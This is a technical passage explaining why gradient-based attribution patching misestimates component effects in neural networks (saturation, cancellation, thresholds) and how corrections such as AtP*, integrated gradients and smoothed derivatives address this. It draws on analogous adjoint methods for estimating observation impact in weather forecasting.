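Networks contain two kinds of threshold. One is the kink in a ReLU neuron, where the slope changes at zero but the output doesn't jump. Rain in Errico's storm model had the same kink. The model's large-scale scheme returned supersaturated air to 100% humidity, so the rain was roughly proportional to max(0, humidity − saturation).

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a ReLU's gradient is zero when its input is negative. If a patch moves the neuron's input from −1 to 4, its output rises from 0 to 4, but the estimated effect is zero. One can avoid this by patching the output instead and multiplying its change of 4 by the sensitivity of J to the output. This helps only with the neuron itself. An earlier attention head that would have activated the neuron still gets no credit for that, because its gradient has to pass through the inactive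 ReLU. Many current language models use smooth activation functions, which have the same problem in a milder form.

In a mixture-of-experts model, J can jump when the router switches experts. The router scores a set of MLPs, the experts, for each token, and only those with the highest scores run. Suppose the router picks one expert and scores expert A at 1.2 and expert B at 1.0. If a patch lowers A's score by 0.3, B runs instead. If A was adding 1 to J and B subtracts 1, J falls by 2. The gradient from the unpatched run can reflect how A's output scales with its score, but it contains nothing about B's output because B didn't run.

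Jumps harm the linear estimate more than kinks do when many units are involved. If thousands of neurons, grid boxes or tokens lie at various distances from their thresholds, halving a perturbation halves the number that cross. With kinks, it also halves the typical error from each crossing, so the total error falls to a quarter and the linear estimate becomes relatively more accurate. With jumps, the error from each crossing stays the same, so the total error only halves. The effect itself also halves, so the percentage error doesn't change. Tests of a sample of exact patches on a mixture-of-experts model should therefore also record how often a patch changes the choice of experts.

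### Saturated attention

An attention head converts its query–key scores into weights with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum. If a patch changes a single key, then for any given query only one score changes, and the weight p on that position follows the S-shaped sigmoid function

p = σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where z is the score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all the other scores. At z = 8, the head puts 99.97% of its weight on the position. Suppose that a patch moves z to −2, where the weight is 12%.

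| Method | Change in p |
|---|---|
| Gradient at z = 8 | −0.003 |
| Gradient and second derivative at z = 8 | −0.020 |
| Gradient at z = −2 | −1.05 |
| Actual change | −0.88 |

The slope at z = 8 is p(1 − p) ≈ 0.000335. Multiplying it by the change of −10 gives an estimate about a 260th of the actual effect. The second derivative is nearly as small as the slope, so including it hardly improves the estimate, but it can be used to detect the problem. The reliability score that Zhang and Wang compute from second derivatives is about 5 here, far above their threshold of 0.3.

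The gradient at the other end of the patch overestimates the effect by only 19%, so a researcher who patches in the opposite direction, from the low-weight prompt to the high-weight one, would notice this head. Neither direction is safer in general, because a different head may be saturated on the other prompt.

Saturation also affects attributions to a network's inputs and to the connections between its components. The function 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ, an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, but its slope at 1 is only 0.034. *EAP-GP* (2025) points out that a connection can look unimportant because the gradient is almost zero at one end of the patch, even though the gradient at the other end is not. Averaging gradients at several points between the two runs, which the next section covers, reduces this problem.

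### Paths that nearly cancel

The gradient for a component adds its direct effect on the output to its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the gradient estimates a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.98. Their sum, 0.02, would place the component far down a ranking by estimated effect. But if the later layers saturate and the indirect effect stops at −0.50, the actual total effect is 0.50, or 25 times the estimate.

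Even mild saturation can cause a large error in the estimate. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the true indirect effect is −0.89 and the component's actual effect is 0.11, more than five times the estimate. Without the direct path, the same 10% error would hardly matter.

A small estimate can also be correct when it is the sum of large opposing parts. Errico's uniform moistening had one seventh the effect of the change whose signs matched the sensitivity's. The opposing effects really did cancel, and the gradient predicted the small net effect to within 2%.

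The two cases differ in how closely the parts cancel. In Errico's case, the positive and negative parts were in a ratio of roughly 4 to 3, so a 1% error in the larger part would change the total by about 4%. In the network example, a 1% error in the direct effect changes the total by 50%. Comparing the size of the parts with their sum is therefore useful before dismissing a component with a small estimate. If the parts are many times larger than the sum, only an actual patch can show whether the cancellation is real.

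### AtP\* and its two corrections

Kramár and colleagues identified saturation and cancellation as two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components of language models. They proposed a correction for each and called the combined method AtP\*.

The experiments used Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, each MLP neuron at each token position was a separate component. In the other, the components were the query, key, value and output of each attention head at each position. J was the negative log-probability of the correct next token. The prompts included a pair whose answer was the country of Barcelona or Beijing, a pair about people exchanging a drink in a bar, and a pair of unrelated passages from a large text collection. Two larger sets held 120 pairs about names and 100 pairs that called for "a" or "an".

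They measured the actual patching effects for reference, then counted the forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest true effects. This count included the passes spent checking candidates in order of estimated effect. A false positive adds only one pass, while a false negative can add thousands.

**Recomputing the attention.** Many of the components that ordinary attribution patching missed were queries and keys whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. For these, AtP\* computes the new weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

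impact ≈ (patched weights − clean weights) · ∂J/∂weights

In the sigmoid example, suppose J's sensitivity to the weight p is 2. The ordinary estimate of the change in J is −0.007, and the corrected estimate is 2 × (−0.88) = −1.76. Any remaining error comes from the computation after the attention weights.

For queries, this requires one extra attention calculation, with the queries from one prompt and the keys from the other. Keys are harder because each one affects the weights of many queries. If every set of weights were recomputed for every key, the number of operations would grow with the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by noting that when one score changes, the weights on all the other positions stay in the same proportions to one another. One number then describes the whole change, and the number of operations grows only with the square of the length. The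 full correction for queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

**Dropping gradients layer by layer.** To expose cancellation, AtP\* uses a method called GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. If the layer carried one of two cancelling effects, the other becomes visible. For a model with L layers, GradDrop adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1, because the estimate is zero when the component's own layer is dropped.

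Suppose the component with effects of +1.00 and −0.98 is in a 24-layer model, and its whole indirect effect runs through one later layer. Dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.02. The final score is (1.00 + 0.44)/23 ≈ 0.06, which is three times the original estimate but only an eighth of the actual effect. GradDrop can therefore move a component up the list of candidates for patching, but its scores shouldn't be read as effect sizes.

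### How well the corrections worked

Even without corrections, attribution patching found the important components with fewer forward passes than alternatives such as patching components in random order or in groups. It did only somewhat worse on the unrelated passages, so its success did not depend on carefully matched prompts.

Recomputing the attention accounted for most of the reduction in false negatives for attention components in the 12-billion-parameter model. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons. Kramár and colleagues compared these neurons' direct and total effects as evidence that cancellation had hidden them. In two of the three clearest cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total, which requires a large opposing indirect effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

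GradDrop was less useful over many prompts, because effects tend to nearly cancel on some prompts but not on others. Since it also requires a backward pass for every layer, Kramár and colleagues recommend the full AtP\* only for single prompt pairs. For sets of prompts, they recommend recomputing the attention for attention components and using ordinary attribution patching for neurons. They take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompts. Otherwise, a component that raises J on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half would appear to have no effect.

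Kramár and colleagues evaluated how well the methods ranked components, but not whether the estimated sizes were right or how common false positives were. All the models they tested came from one family. On the name prompts, AtP\* did noticeably worse for patches in the opposite direction, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

### A bound on what was missed

AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues devised a way to bound how large a missed effect could be. They patch many components at once instead of testing a sample of low-ranked components one at a time. Each run includes each component with a small probability, such as 1%. For each component, they compare the average effect of the runs that included it with the average of those that did not.

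Suppose J changes by −0.30 on average when a certain neuron is among those patched and by −0.25 when it isn't, so the neuron's estimated effect is −0.05. If the standard error of this difference is 0.01, the 99% upper limit on the size of the effect is about 0.05 + 2.33 × 0.01 = 0.073. The bound is the largest such limit among all components outside the top candidates. Kramár and colleagues calculated it for everything outside the top 1,024, at confidence levels of up to 99.9%. In one example, the bound fell to the size of the largest missed effect fairly early in the sampling.

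The method assumes that the effects of components patched together roughly add up. If pairs of components interact, the estimate for one component is off by the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions with all the others. Even at an inclusion probability of 1%, this error can be large, because the sum may cover thousands of components. If a neuron had an interaction of 0.001 with each of 10,000 others, all of the same sign, the error would be 0.1, which is larger than the limit of 0.073 in the example. The bound is therefore reliable only if interactions are weak or mostly cancel.

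### Later work on misses and false alarms

Zhang and Wang argue that corrections like those in AtP\* are incomplete because most of the error arises further downstream. For a neuron with input z and output a = f(z), the chain rule gives

d²J/dz² = (dJ/da) f″(z) + (d²J/da²) f′(z)²

The first term comes from the neuron's own activation function and the second from the rest of the network. In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the total curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than f″(z), and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with f″(z) produced errors above 750%.

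This is weaker evidence against local corrections than it seems. Zhang and Wang write the local correction as ½f″(z)δ², without the factor dJ/da, which may explain some of the mismatch. Their results also show that the activation function matters a great deal for neurons. Correcting the estimates with second derivatives through the whole network removed 56–67% of the error for patches before the activation function, but only 2–7% for patches after it. Replacing a neuron's input has the same effect on the network as replacing its output with the corresponding value, so the extra curvature before the function probably comes from the function itself.

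Their argument is stronger for the outputs of attention heads, which don't pass straight into a softmax or an activation function. In GPT-2, for example, attribution patching ranked one head 27th instead of 7th, and the second-derivative correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang left AtP\* out of their comparison because it works with different components, so they didn't test whether its corrections are enough for queries and keys.

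Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a kind of miss that recomputing the attention doesn't fix. Suppose that a head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two positions that hold the same value, 1. Lowering one score shifts weight to the other position, and the output stays at 1. In general, the sensitivity of J to the score of position j is

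∂J/∂score_j = p_j Σ p_k(g_j − g_k)

where p is the attention weight and g is the sensitivity of J to that weight. If all the positions with substantial weight contribute the same thing, the differences vanish and so does the gradient.

Here the gradient correctly estimates the effect of patching one score as zero. The output changes only when both scores are patched, so activation patching of single components misses their effect too. Edin and colleagues treat the zero estimate as an error because they want to know what happens when several components change at once. They propose a modified backward pass, which is one of the replacement rules discussed later.

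They also explain one way the gradient can overestimate an effect. A query–key score is a product, and both factors may depend on the same earlier activation X. In their example, the query is 4X and the key is 5X, so the score is 20X². Moving X from 3 to 0 lowers the score by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360 because it adds the full effects through the query and the key. The overestimate depends on the replacement value. If X moves only from 3 to 2, the gradient predicts a fall of 120 and the actual fall is 100.

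False alarms matter most when a researcher draws conclusions from the estimates alone. In the robot-control model π0.5, the estimate for changes of direction in the instruction had the wrong sign. For the other kinds of instruction change, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* reports that the estimates were reasonably good in early layers but increasingly underestimated the actual effects in later ones. This is somewhat surprising, because a patch in a later layer passes through less of the network.

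Errors can also persist across prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that averaging over prompts reduced the cancellation problem, but averaging can't remove an error that has the same sign on every prompt. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found many such errors. In a GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error, and each component's error on one set of prompts was a good predictor of its error on another.

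The researchers used this to correct estimates of the average effects of attention heads in two Qwen models. They patched some heads on a few calibration prompts, calculated each head's average error and added it to that head's average estimate on new prompts. For factual questions, this reduced the error in the average estimates by 75–79% without any patching on the new prompts.

For name prompts in Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure increased the error by 52%. The researchers had patched heads in order of their estimated effects, so many heads were probably measured only on prompts where their estimates were unusually large. The errors on those prompts may not have been typical. A correction of this kind needs calibration prompts chosen without regard to the estimates.

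## Combining gradients from several points

The gradients at the two ends of the patch gave very different estimates for the saturated attention head because each measures the sensitivity near only one end. A path-integrated gradient averages gradients from several points between two runs, so it can account for changes in sensitivity between them. Weather centres use a two-point version to estimate observation impact because a single gradient gives about twice the true value.

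### The Langland–Baker formula

Rolf Langland and Nancy Baker introduced the formula in 2004. It compares two forecasts for the same time, one started from the background x_b and the other from the analysis x_a. Any difference between them comes from the observations. Gelaro, Langland and Todling, in *Recent developments in the use and understanding of adjoint-derived estimates*, define the measure as the squared forecast error

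e = (f − v)ᵀC(f − v)

where f is the forecast, v is the verifying state, and C weights errors in different variables by energy. The analysis is

x_a = x_b + Kd

where d is the list of innovations and K is the matrix that turns them into corrections on the model grid. If f_b and f_a are the forecasts from the background and the analysis, the estimated change in forecast error is

δe ≈ dᵀKᵀg, with g = M_bᵀC(f_b − v) + M_aᵀC(f_a − v)

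Here M_bᵀ and M_aᵀ are the adjoint models for the two forecasts. Each carries its forecast's weighted error back to the starting time. Kᵀ, the adjoint of the assimilation system, converts the sum of the two results into one weight per observation. Multiplying that weight by the innovation gives the observation's impact, which is negative if the observation reduced the error. The calculation takes about as much computation as repeating the analysis and the forecast, however many observations there are.

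The gradient of e with respect to the starting state is 2MᵀC(f − v), so g is the average of the gradients at the background and the analysis. Todling's *Comparing Two Approaches for Assessing Observation Impact* gives the same formula with an explicit factor of ½. Averaging the two ends is the trapezoid rule, which estimates the area under a curve from its height at each end.

Suppose e = x² and the observations move x from 2 to 0.5, a step of −1.5. The actual change in e is 0.25 − 4 = −3.75. The gradient, 2x, is 4 at the start and 1 at the end, so the starting gradient predicts a change of −6 and the ending gradient predicts −1.5. The average of the two predictions is −3.75, which is exact. This average is exact for any quadratic measure of x because the gradient changes at a constant rate between the two points.

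Langland's *Estimation of Observation Value Using the NAVDAS Adjoint System* describes an earlier procedure that carried back a single gradient and used ½e as its measure. Anyone comparing published impacts should check for this factor, because an estimate of ½e that is twice too large looks correct if mistaken for an estimate of e.

### Why one gradient gives about twice the impact

Gelaro and colleagues tested these estimates in NASA's GEOS-5 forecasting system. For each day of July 2005, they compared the adjoint estimates with the actual difference in error between the two 24-hour forecasts. The observations reduced the error every day. The estimate that used only the gradient at the background was about twice the actual reduction, while the Langland–Baker estimate was within about 15% of it overall.

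A third estimate, which paired each forecast's error with the adjoint of the other forecast, did about equally well. Gelaro and Zhu (2007) call this estimate second-order and the Langland–Baker formula third-order, following Errico's derivation from a Taylor series. Other papers call the Langland–Baker formula second-order, so the labels don't reliably identify which formula a paper used.

In *First-order and higher-order approximations of observation impact* (2007), Trémolet explained that the factor of two arises because e is quadratic and the analysis lies close to its minimum. If the trapezoid rule is exact, the actual change is half the sum of the two single-gradient estimates. At the minimum, the gradient is zero, so the estimate from that end is also zero and the actual change is half the estimate from the other end.

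This can happen even when the analysis leaves most of the error in place. Suppose the forecast error has two components, (3, 4), and the observations correct only the first, leaving (0, 4). The squared error falls from 25 to 16, a change of −9. The gradient at the start is (6, 8), and its product with the correction (−3, 0) is −18. The estimate is exactly twice the actual change because moving further in the direction of the correction would not reduce the error. In the one-variable example, the analysis stopped short of the minimum, so the ratio was only 6/3.75 = 1.6.

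Halving a single-gradient estimate therefore does not work in general, because network patches rarely end at a minimum of J, and the logit difference has no natural minimum.

The estimates that used both forecasts still slightly understated the benefit of the observations. Gelaro and colleagues attribute this mostly to the adjoint model, which left out moist processes. Averaging over more points can't correct that kind of error, because every gradient in the average has it.

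### From two points to a whole path

In 2009, Dacian Daescu and Ricardo Todling showed that the Langland–Baker formula is one of a family. As Daescu explains in *Sensitivity analysis in variational data assimilation and applications*, the family starts from an exact expression. Let δx = x_a − x_b. Then

δe = ∫₀¹ δxᵀ∇e(x_b + sδx) ds

As s goes from 0 to 1, the starting state moves along a straight line from the background to the analysis. Each small step changes e by the step times the local gradient, and the integral adds up these changes. Approximating the integral requires gradients at only a few points and no second derivatives, which are impractical to compute in a full forecast model.

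Daescu (2009), in *Adjoint Estimation to Observing System Experiments Outcomes*, lists three such rules. The trapezoid rule uses the gradients at the two ends. The midpoint rule uses only the gradient halfway between them, which takes one adjoint run instead of two but requires another forecast from the averaged state. Simpson's rule uses all three gradients and gives the middle one four times the weight of each of the others.

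Machine-learning researchers arrived at the same integral separately. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed integrated gradients as a way to attribute a network's output to its inputs. With a for the clean input and r for its replacement, the attribution to input i is

(r_i − a_i) ∫₀¹ ∂J/∂a_i ds, with the derivative taken at a + s(r − a)

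They start from the baseline instead of the clean input, which reverses the sign. In either direction, the attributions to all the inputs add up to the actual difference in J between the two runs. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. Observation impacts also satisfy completeness, apart from errors in the adjoint and the integration rule.

Completeness gives a numerical check. If the sum of the attributions differs from the actual change in J by 10%, the calculation needs more points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough. The check works only for a complete set of inputs, or for everything that passes through one layer, because adding attributions across layers would count some effects twice. A correct total also doesn't show that the individual attributions are right, since their errors can cancel.

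The saturated attention head shows how much the choice of points can matter. The patch moved the relative score z from 8 to −2:

| Gradients of the attention weight taken at | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| z = 8 | −0.003 |
| Both ends (trapezoid rule) | −0.53 |
| The midpoint, z = 3 | −0.45 |
| Both ends and the midpoint (Simpson's rule) | −0.48 |
| Midpoints of two equal intervals | −1.20 |
| Midpoints of five equal intervals | −0.89 |
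| Actual change | −0.88 |

Nearly all of the change happens between z = 3 and z = −2. Simpson's rule is slightly less accurate than the trapezoid rule here because none of its points lies in the steepest part, although it is much more accurate for smooth, gently curving functions. With two intervals, one midpoint falls close to the steepest point and counts for half the path. Five points happen to be enough for this head, but a head whose score changes by 40 would need more because the steep part would take up a smaller share of the path.

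### Averaging the two runs at every step

The midpoint rule reruns the model from an averaged starting state. Stappers and Barkmeijer instead average the two complete runs, which makes the tangent linear forecast exact for a large class of models.

They consider models of the form

dX/dt = q(X, X) + b(X) + c

where X is the state, every term in q multiplies two state variables, b is linear and c is constant. Products of two variables are common in weather models. For example, the rate at which wind carries warm air into a region depends on wind speed times the temperature gradient. Let X + x be a second run. Subtracting the equation for the first run gives

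dx/dt = q(X, x) + q(x, X) + b(x) + q(x, x)

The ordinary tangent linear model around X contains the first three terms and leaves out q(x, x). If we evaluate the same derivative around X + x/2, it becomes

q(X + x/2, x) + q(x, X + x/2) + b(x)

Multiplying this out gives the first three terms again, plus ½q(x, x) from each of the two products. The halves add up to the missing term, so the linear model now predicts the difference between the runs exactly. With a single variable, the identity is (X + x)² − X² = 2(X + x/2)x.

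The state X + x/2 is the average of the two runs at every moment, and the model usually could not produce it in any run. For example, suppose a model squares its input twice, so that u = a² and J = u². The run with a = 1 gives u = 1 and J = 1, and the run with a = 2 gives u = 4 and J = 16.

| Derivatives taken at | Estimated change in J |
|---|---|
| The first run | 4 |
| The second run | 32 |
| Both runs, then averaged | 18 |
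| A new run from a = 1.5, which has u = 2.25 | 13.5 |
| The average at each step, a = 1.5 and u = 2.5 | 15 |
| Actual change | 15 |

Integrated gradients would also reach 15 here, but only by using more points along the path from a = 1 to a = 2.

A forecaster who has both runs can subtract one from the other and doesn't need a linear model to predict the difference. Stappers and Barkmeijer therefore start with a rough guess at the perturbation x, run the tangent linear model around X + x/2, use the result as a better guess and repeat. They tested this in a simplified three-level model of the atmosphere, with two starting states taken 100 days apart so that the perturbation was far larger than a typical analysis error. After two days, the ordinary tangent linear forecast had a similarity of 0.55 to the true difference, where 1 means the same pattern. The first iteration of the new method,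 which assumed that the perturbation would keep its initial value, had a similarity of 0.73. The next three reached 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99.

When the starting states were two days apart, the ordinary linear regime lasted slightly more than a day, and each repetition added about half a day. Longer forecasts need more repetitions because the first linear forecast can become very large towards the end. Half of this oversized perturbation then goes into the next linearization, which can make the second attempt worse than the first. Damping that disappears as the guesses converge reduced this problem.

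When Stappers and Barkmeijer used the true average of the two runs, the linear model remained accurate for about 210 days, until rounding errors dominated. This confirms their derivation but doesn't extend practical forecasts to 210 days, because they needed the second nonlinear run to compute the average.

The method is more useful for tracing a forecast error back to the starting error that caused it. In a 40-variable test model, about four backward runs estimated the starting error of a two-day forecast almost perfectly. These runs used the inverse of the tangent linear model, which recovers an earlier perturbation, rather than the adjoint, which propagates a gradient backward.

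Real weather models also contain processes that aren't quadratic. For cubic terms in x, linearizing around the average recovers three-quarters of the correct value, and for quartic terms half. Some functions, including exponentials and sines, can be made quadratic by adding variables to the model. Stappers and Barkmeijer present this as evidence that the class is broad, but they don't claim that a full forecast model belongs to it.

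A transformer also contains products of this kind, such as query times key and attention weight times value. In the example from Edin and colleagues, the score is 20X² and the clean gradient gave twice the true effect of moving X from 3 to 0. The gradient at the midpoint, 1.5, gives the correct fall of 180. The softmax, the normalisation of the residual stream and the activation functions aren't quadratic, so a single midpoint can give the wrong effect for them. For the saturated head above, it captured only half of the effect.

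### Relinearization in operational forecasting

Weather centres recompute derivatives around improved states when they make an analysis. ECMWF's 4D-Var runs the full forecast model from the current best starting state, linearizes around that run, and uses the linearized model on a coarser grid to compute a correction. It then adds the correction and repeats the process from the new state. Forecasters call each repetition an outer loop. The system discards the old gradient instead of averaging it with the new one because its purpose is to find the best starting state, which doesn't require accounting for the whole change from the background.

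Bonavita, Lean and Holm (2018), in *Nonlinear effects in 4D-Var*, tested how many outer loops ECMWF needed. The operational system used three at the time. With only one, which amounts to a purely linear analysis, analyses and forecasts became significantly worse. Four or five loops brought small but statistically significant improvements in the lower atmosphere. Five loops made some results in the stratosphere worse, apparently because the full and linearized models used different time steps. The problem disappeared when the time steps were equal.

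They also examined a night of severe storms near the coast of Texas and Louisiana in May 2017. The standard deviation of the difference between observed and modelled upper-level winds was 2.30 m/s before the analysis, 2.12 after one loop, 1.71 after three and 1.62 after five. More loops brought no further improvement. A linear formula converts the model's state into predictions of these wind observations, so repeating the loop helped because the weather model itself is nonlinear.

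Repeated linearization complicates the attribution of a forecast to its observations. With two loops, the total correction is

x_a − x_b = K₂d₂ + K₂H₂K₁d₁

where the numbers refer to the loops and H₂ is the linearized rule for predicting the observations from the model state. The first loop's innovations affect the result through the second loop as well, so the adjoint has to carry their weights back through both. This formula still treats K₂ and H₂ as fixed, although both depend on the state that the first loop produced. Trémolet (2008), in *Computation of observation sensitivity and observation impact in incremental variational data assimilation*, shows that including this dependence would take a second-order adjoint of the whole assimilation system, which is impractical. Gelaro and colleagues used the approximate version for NASA's two-loop system and warn that the neglected terms may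 be important, especially in 4D-Var.

### Path-integrated gradients for circuits

In networks, researchers have mainly used path-integrated gradients to find circuits. The starting point is edge attribution patching, the method that *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* introduced for scoring connections. The estimated effect of the connection from component u to a later component v is

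(patched output of u − clean output of u) · ∂J/∂(input of v)

This works because v takes its input from the residual stream, a sum that includes the output of u. The product estimates what would happen if only v received the patched output. One backward pass gives the gradient at the input of every component, and scoring each pair then takes only a dot product. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* removes the connections with the smallest scores and keeps the rest as the circuit. On average across the paper's tasks, this recovered known circuits better than earlier methods, including ones that patched connections directly.

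Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Yonatan Belinkov added integrated gradients in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). Their version, EAP-IG, runs the network on several blends of the clean and corrupted input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. It averages the gradients at each component's input over these runs and multiplies the average by the same change in output as before. They found that the resulting circuits usually reproduced the full model's behaviour better than those from the one-gradient method.

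The average also solves the problem that the KL divergence has zero gradient at the clean run. For the earlier patch from 0.9/0.1 to 0.6/0.4, the gradient at the patched end gives an estimated change of 0.54, while Simpson's rule gives 0.226, which matches the actual value.

EAP-IG doesn't fully inherit completeness. In the model that squares its input a twice, let u = a² be the component of interest. As a moves evenly from 1 to 2, the average sensitivity of J to u is about 4.67. Multiplying this by the total change in u, 3, gives 14, but J actually changes by 15. Using more points doesn't remove this error, because the method gives every blend equal weight, while u changes faster near the end, where J is also more sensitive to it. Weighting each gradient by the change in u over that part of the path would restore the correct total.

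Another method blends the activations of one layer at a time and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The activations then change at a constant rate, so the attributions within that layer do add up correctly, but every layer needs its own set of runs. On GPT-2 XL, attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes. Five blended inputs raise this to about 17 passes, and five blends for each layer raise it to up to about 720. Both are still far less than exhaustive patching requires, and neither grows with the number of components.

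The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares circuit-finding methods on the same tasks and models. Each method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones, ablates the rest, and measures how well circuits of various sizes reproduce the model's behaviour. Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best. Among the attribution methods, EAP-IG with blended inputs generally did better than the one-gradient version.

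Later work has obtained better circuits from similar scores by selecting the connections differently. In an entry to a shared task based on MIB, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2025) resampled the prompts to find connections with consistent scores and replaced the usual greedy selection with integer programming. Their circuits were more faithful on several of the benchmark's tasks. Some of the remaining error in these circuits therefore comes from the selection step, which extra gradient points would not improve.

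### Dividing up a joint effect

For a single component, the integral of the gradient along its own patch equals the actual patching effect, but one forward pass gives that effect exactly, so the integral is unnecessary. Path-integrated gradients save computation only when the gradients for many components are evaluated at the same points. At those points the other components have changed too, which affects each component's gradient.

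Errico raised this problem for observation impact in 2007. Suppose two observations produce the earlier change in x from 2 to 0.5, with the first contributing −1 and the second −0.5. With e = x², the average gradient is 2.5, so the Langland–Baker impacts are −2.5 and −1.25.

| | First observation | Second observation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying one correction to the background | −3 | −1.75 | −4.75 |
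| Undoing one correction in the analysis | −2 | −0.75 | −2.75 |
| Langland–Baker impact | −2.5 | −1.25 | −3.75 |

The squared error contains the cross-term 2 × (−1) × (−0.5) = 1, which depends on both observations. Each correction therefore reduces the squared error less when the other has already been applied. The Langland–Baker formula assigns half of the cross-term to each observation, so the sum is correct, but the individual figures match neither experiment. Withholding an observation from a real assimilation system would also change K.

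Gelaro and Zhu point out that the single-gradient formula avoids this ambiguity because its weights depend only on the background. The weights in the more accurate formulas depend on all the innovations. Gelaro and colleagues report that the effect appeared small for large classes of observations and global forecast error, but that nobody had shown it to be negligible in general. Estimates for individual observations call for more caution. Only about 50–54% of observations had beneficial estimates on average, and a different division of the cross-terms could change the sign of an estimate close to zero.

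In a network, averaging gradients can make a correct estimate worse. Let J = ab, and let both a and b change from 1 to 0. Patching a alone changes J by −1, and the clean gradient predicts this exactly. Integrated gradients assign −0.5 to each factor, which is a reasonable division of the joint change but only half the effect of either patch. Anyone predicting the effects of single patches should therefore compare both kinds of gradient with a sample of actual patches before choosing one. Path-integrated gradients seem better suited to benchmarks like MIB, which ablate many components at once, and this may partly explain why they do well there.

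### The choice of path

The division also depends on the path. If a falls to 0 before b changes, a gets the whole effect of −1 and b gets nothing, whereas b gets the whole effect if it changes first. All three paths satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line because it treats interchangeable inputs alike, a sensible convention when there is no reason to think one change came first. In a network, one also has to decide whether the line should be straight in the inputs or in a later layer's activations, since an even blend of two inputs generally doesn't produce an even blend of the activations in later layers.

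*EAP-GP* uses gradients to choose a path that avoids flat regions, where points add little information. It reports that this path gives more faithful circuits in GPT-2 models than a straight line does. But an adaptive path makes the attribution harder to interpret, because a component may receive different credit on two prompts only because the paths differed.

Any path between two prompts also passes through inputs that the network does not normally receive. There is usually no token halfway between the embeddings of "Mary" and "John", and the network's response there may have little to do with how it processes either name. If J rises and then falls along the path, the changes cancel in the total, but individual components can still receive large attributions of opposite sign. Plotting J along the path is an easy way to check for this, because the calculation already includes the forward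 passes.

The problem is milder in weather forecasting because the background and the analysis are usually close together, and a state halfway between them is a plausible atmosphere. It can still arise when the two states are far apart or when the method has to guess one of them. Stappers and Barkmeijer note that their intermediate guesses could contain negative humidity or density, and suggest setting such values to zero before linearizing. This wouldn't change the final answer, because the average of two physically possible runs has no negative values. Network activations seldom have such clear limits, so a blend that the network could not produce is harder to recognise.

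## Replacing the exact derivative with a smoother rule

Path-integrated gradients need a forward and a backward pass for every extra point. Another approach takes less computation because it keeps the single backward pass and changes some of its derivatives. The result is no longer the model's gradient, but it can predict the effects of realistic perturbations better than the true gradient does. Weather centres have done this since the 1990s, and several recent methods for language models are very similar.

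### The best slope for a finite change

Suppose that a function has the value f(a) in the control run and that the perturbations of interest, δ, vary around zero. The straight line through the control value that best predicts their effects, by least squares, has the slope

s = average of δ[f(a + δ) − f(a)] / average of δ²

For very small perturbations, s is the derivative of f, but for larger ones s depends on the values of f across the whole range of the perturbations. If δ follows a normal distribution, s is exactly the derivative of a smoothed version of f, whose value at each point is the average of f over the perturbations around that point.

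Suppose a process adds 1 to J once its input passes a threshold, and the control run sits one unit below that threshold. The exact derivative is zero. If the perturbations have a standard deviation of 1, the best slope is 0.24, because some cross the threshold. If the standard deviation is 0.1, almost none do, and the best slope is practically zero. The right amount of smoothing therefore depends on the size of the changes to be predicted.

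### Smoothing the physics of a weather model

Early tangent linear models contained only the dynamics, the equations for how air moves. They left out what meteorologists call the physics, which covers radiation, turbulence, clouds and convection. *Simplified and regular physical parametrizations for incremental four-dimensional variational assimilation* (Janisková, Thépaut and Geleyn, 1999) presents a set of physics schemes for linearised models, designed to be simple, free of abrupt thresholds and still realistic enough. J.-F. Mahfouf published a set for ECMWF in the same year.

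Neither set was the exact derivative of the forecast model's physics. Janisková, in *Physical processes in adjoint models*, argues that an exact derivative isn't needed, because weather centres run the linearised model on a coarser grid, where the physics would behave differently anyway. In the usual procedure, which Janisková and Lopez (2012) describe in *Linearized physics for data assimilation at ECMWF*, developers write a simplified nonlinear scheme, check that it gives realistic short forecasts, and then differentiate it.

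Their main example is the formula for how much of a cloud's water turns into rain during one time step. The fraction is small in thin clouds, rises steeply around a critical amount of water and then levels off. A simplified formula with this shape is

f(x) = 1 − e^(−xᵖ)

where x is the cloud water divided by the critical amount. Let the forecast model use p = 2 and the linearised model use the gentler curve with p = 1. If the control run has x = 0.7, the exact slope is 0.86 and the smoothed slope is 0.50.

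| Change in x | Actual change in f | Exact derivative | Smoothed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | 0.085 | 0.086 | 0.050 |
| +1.3 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.43 | −0.25 |

For the large increase, the exact derivative predicts almost twice the actual change, and the predicted change would turn more than 100% of the cloud water into rain. The smoothed derivative overestimates the change by only 9%. For the small increase, the exact derivative is almost perfect and the smoothed one underestimates the change by 42%. For the decrease, neither is clearly better.

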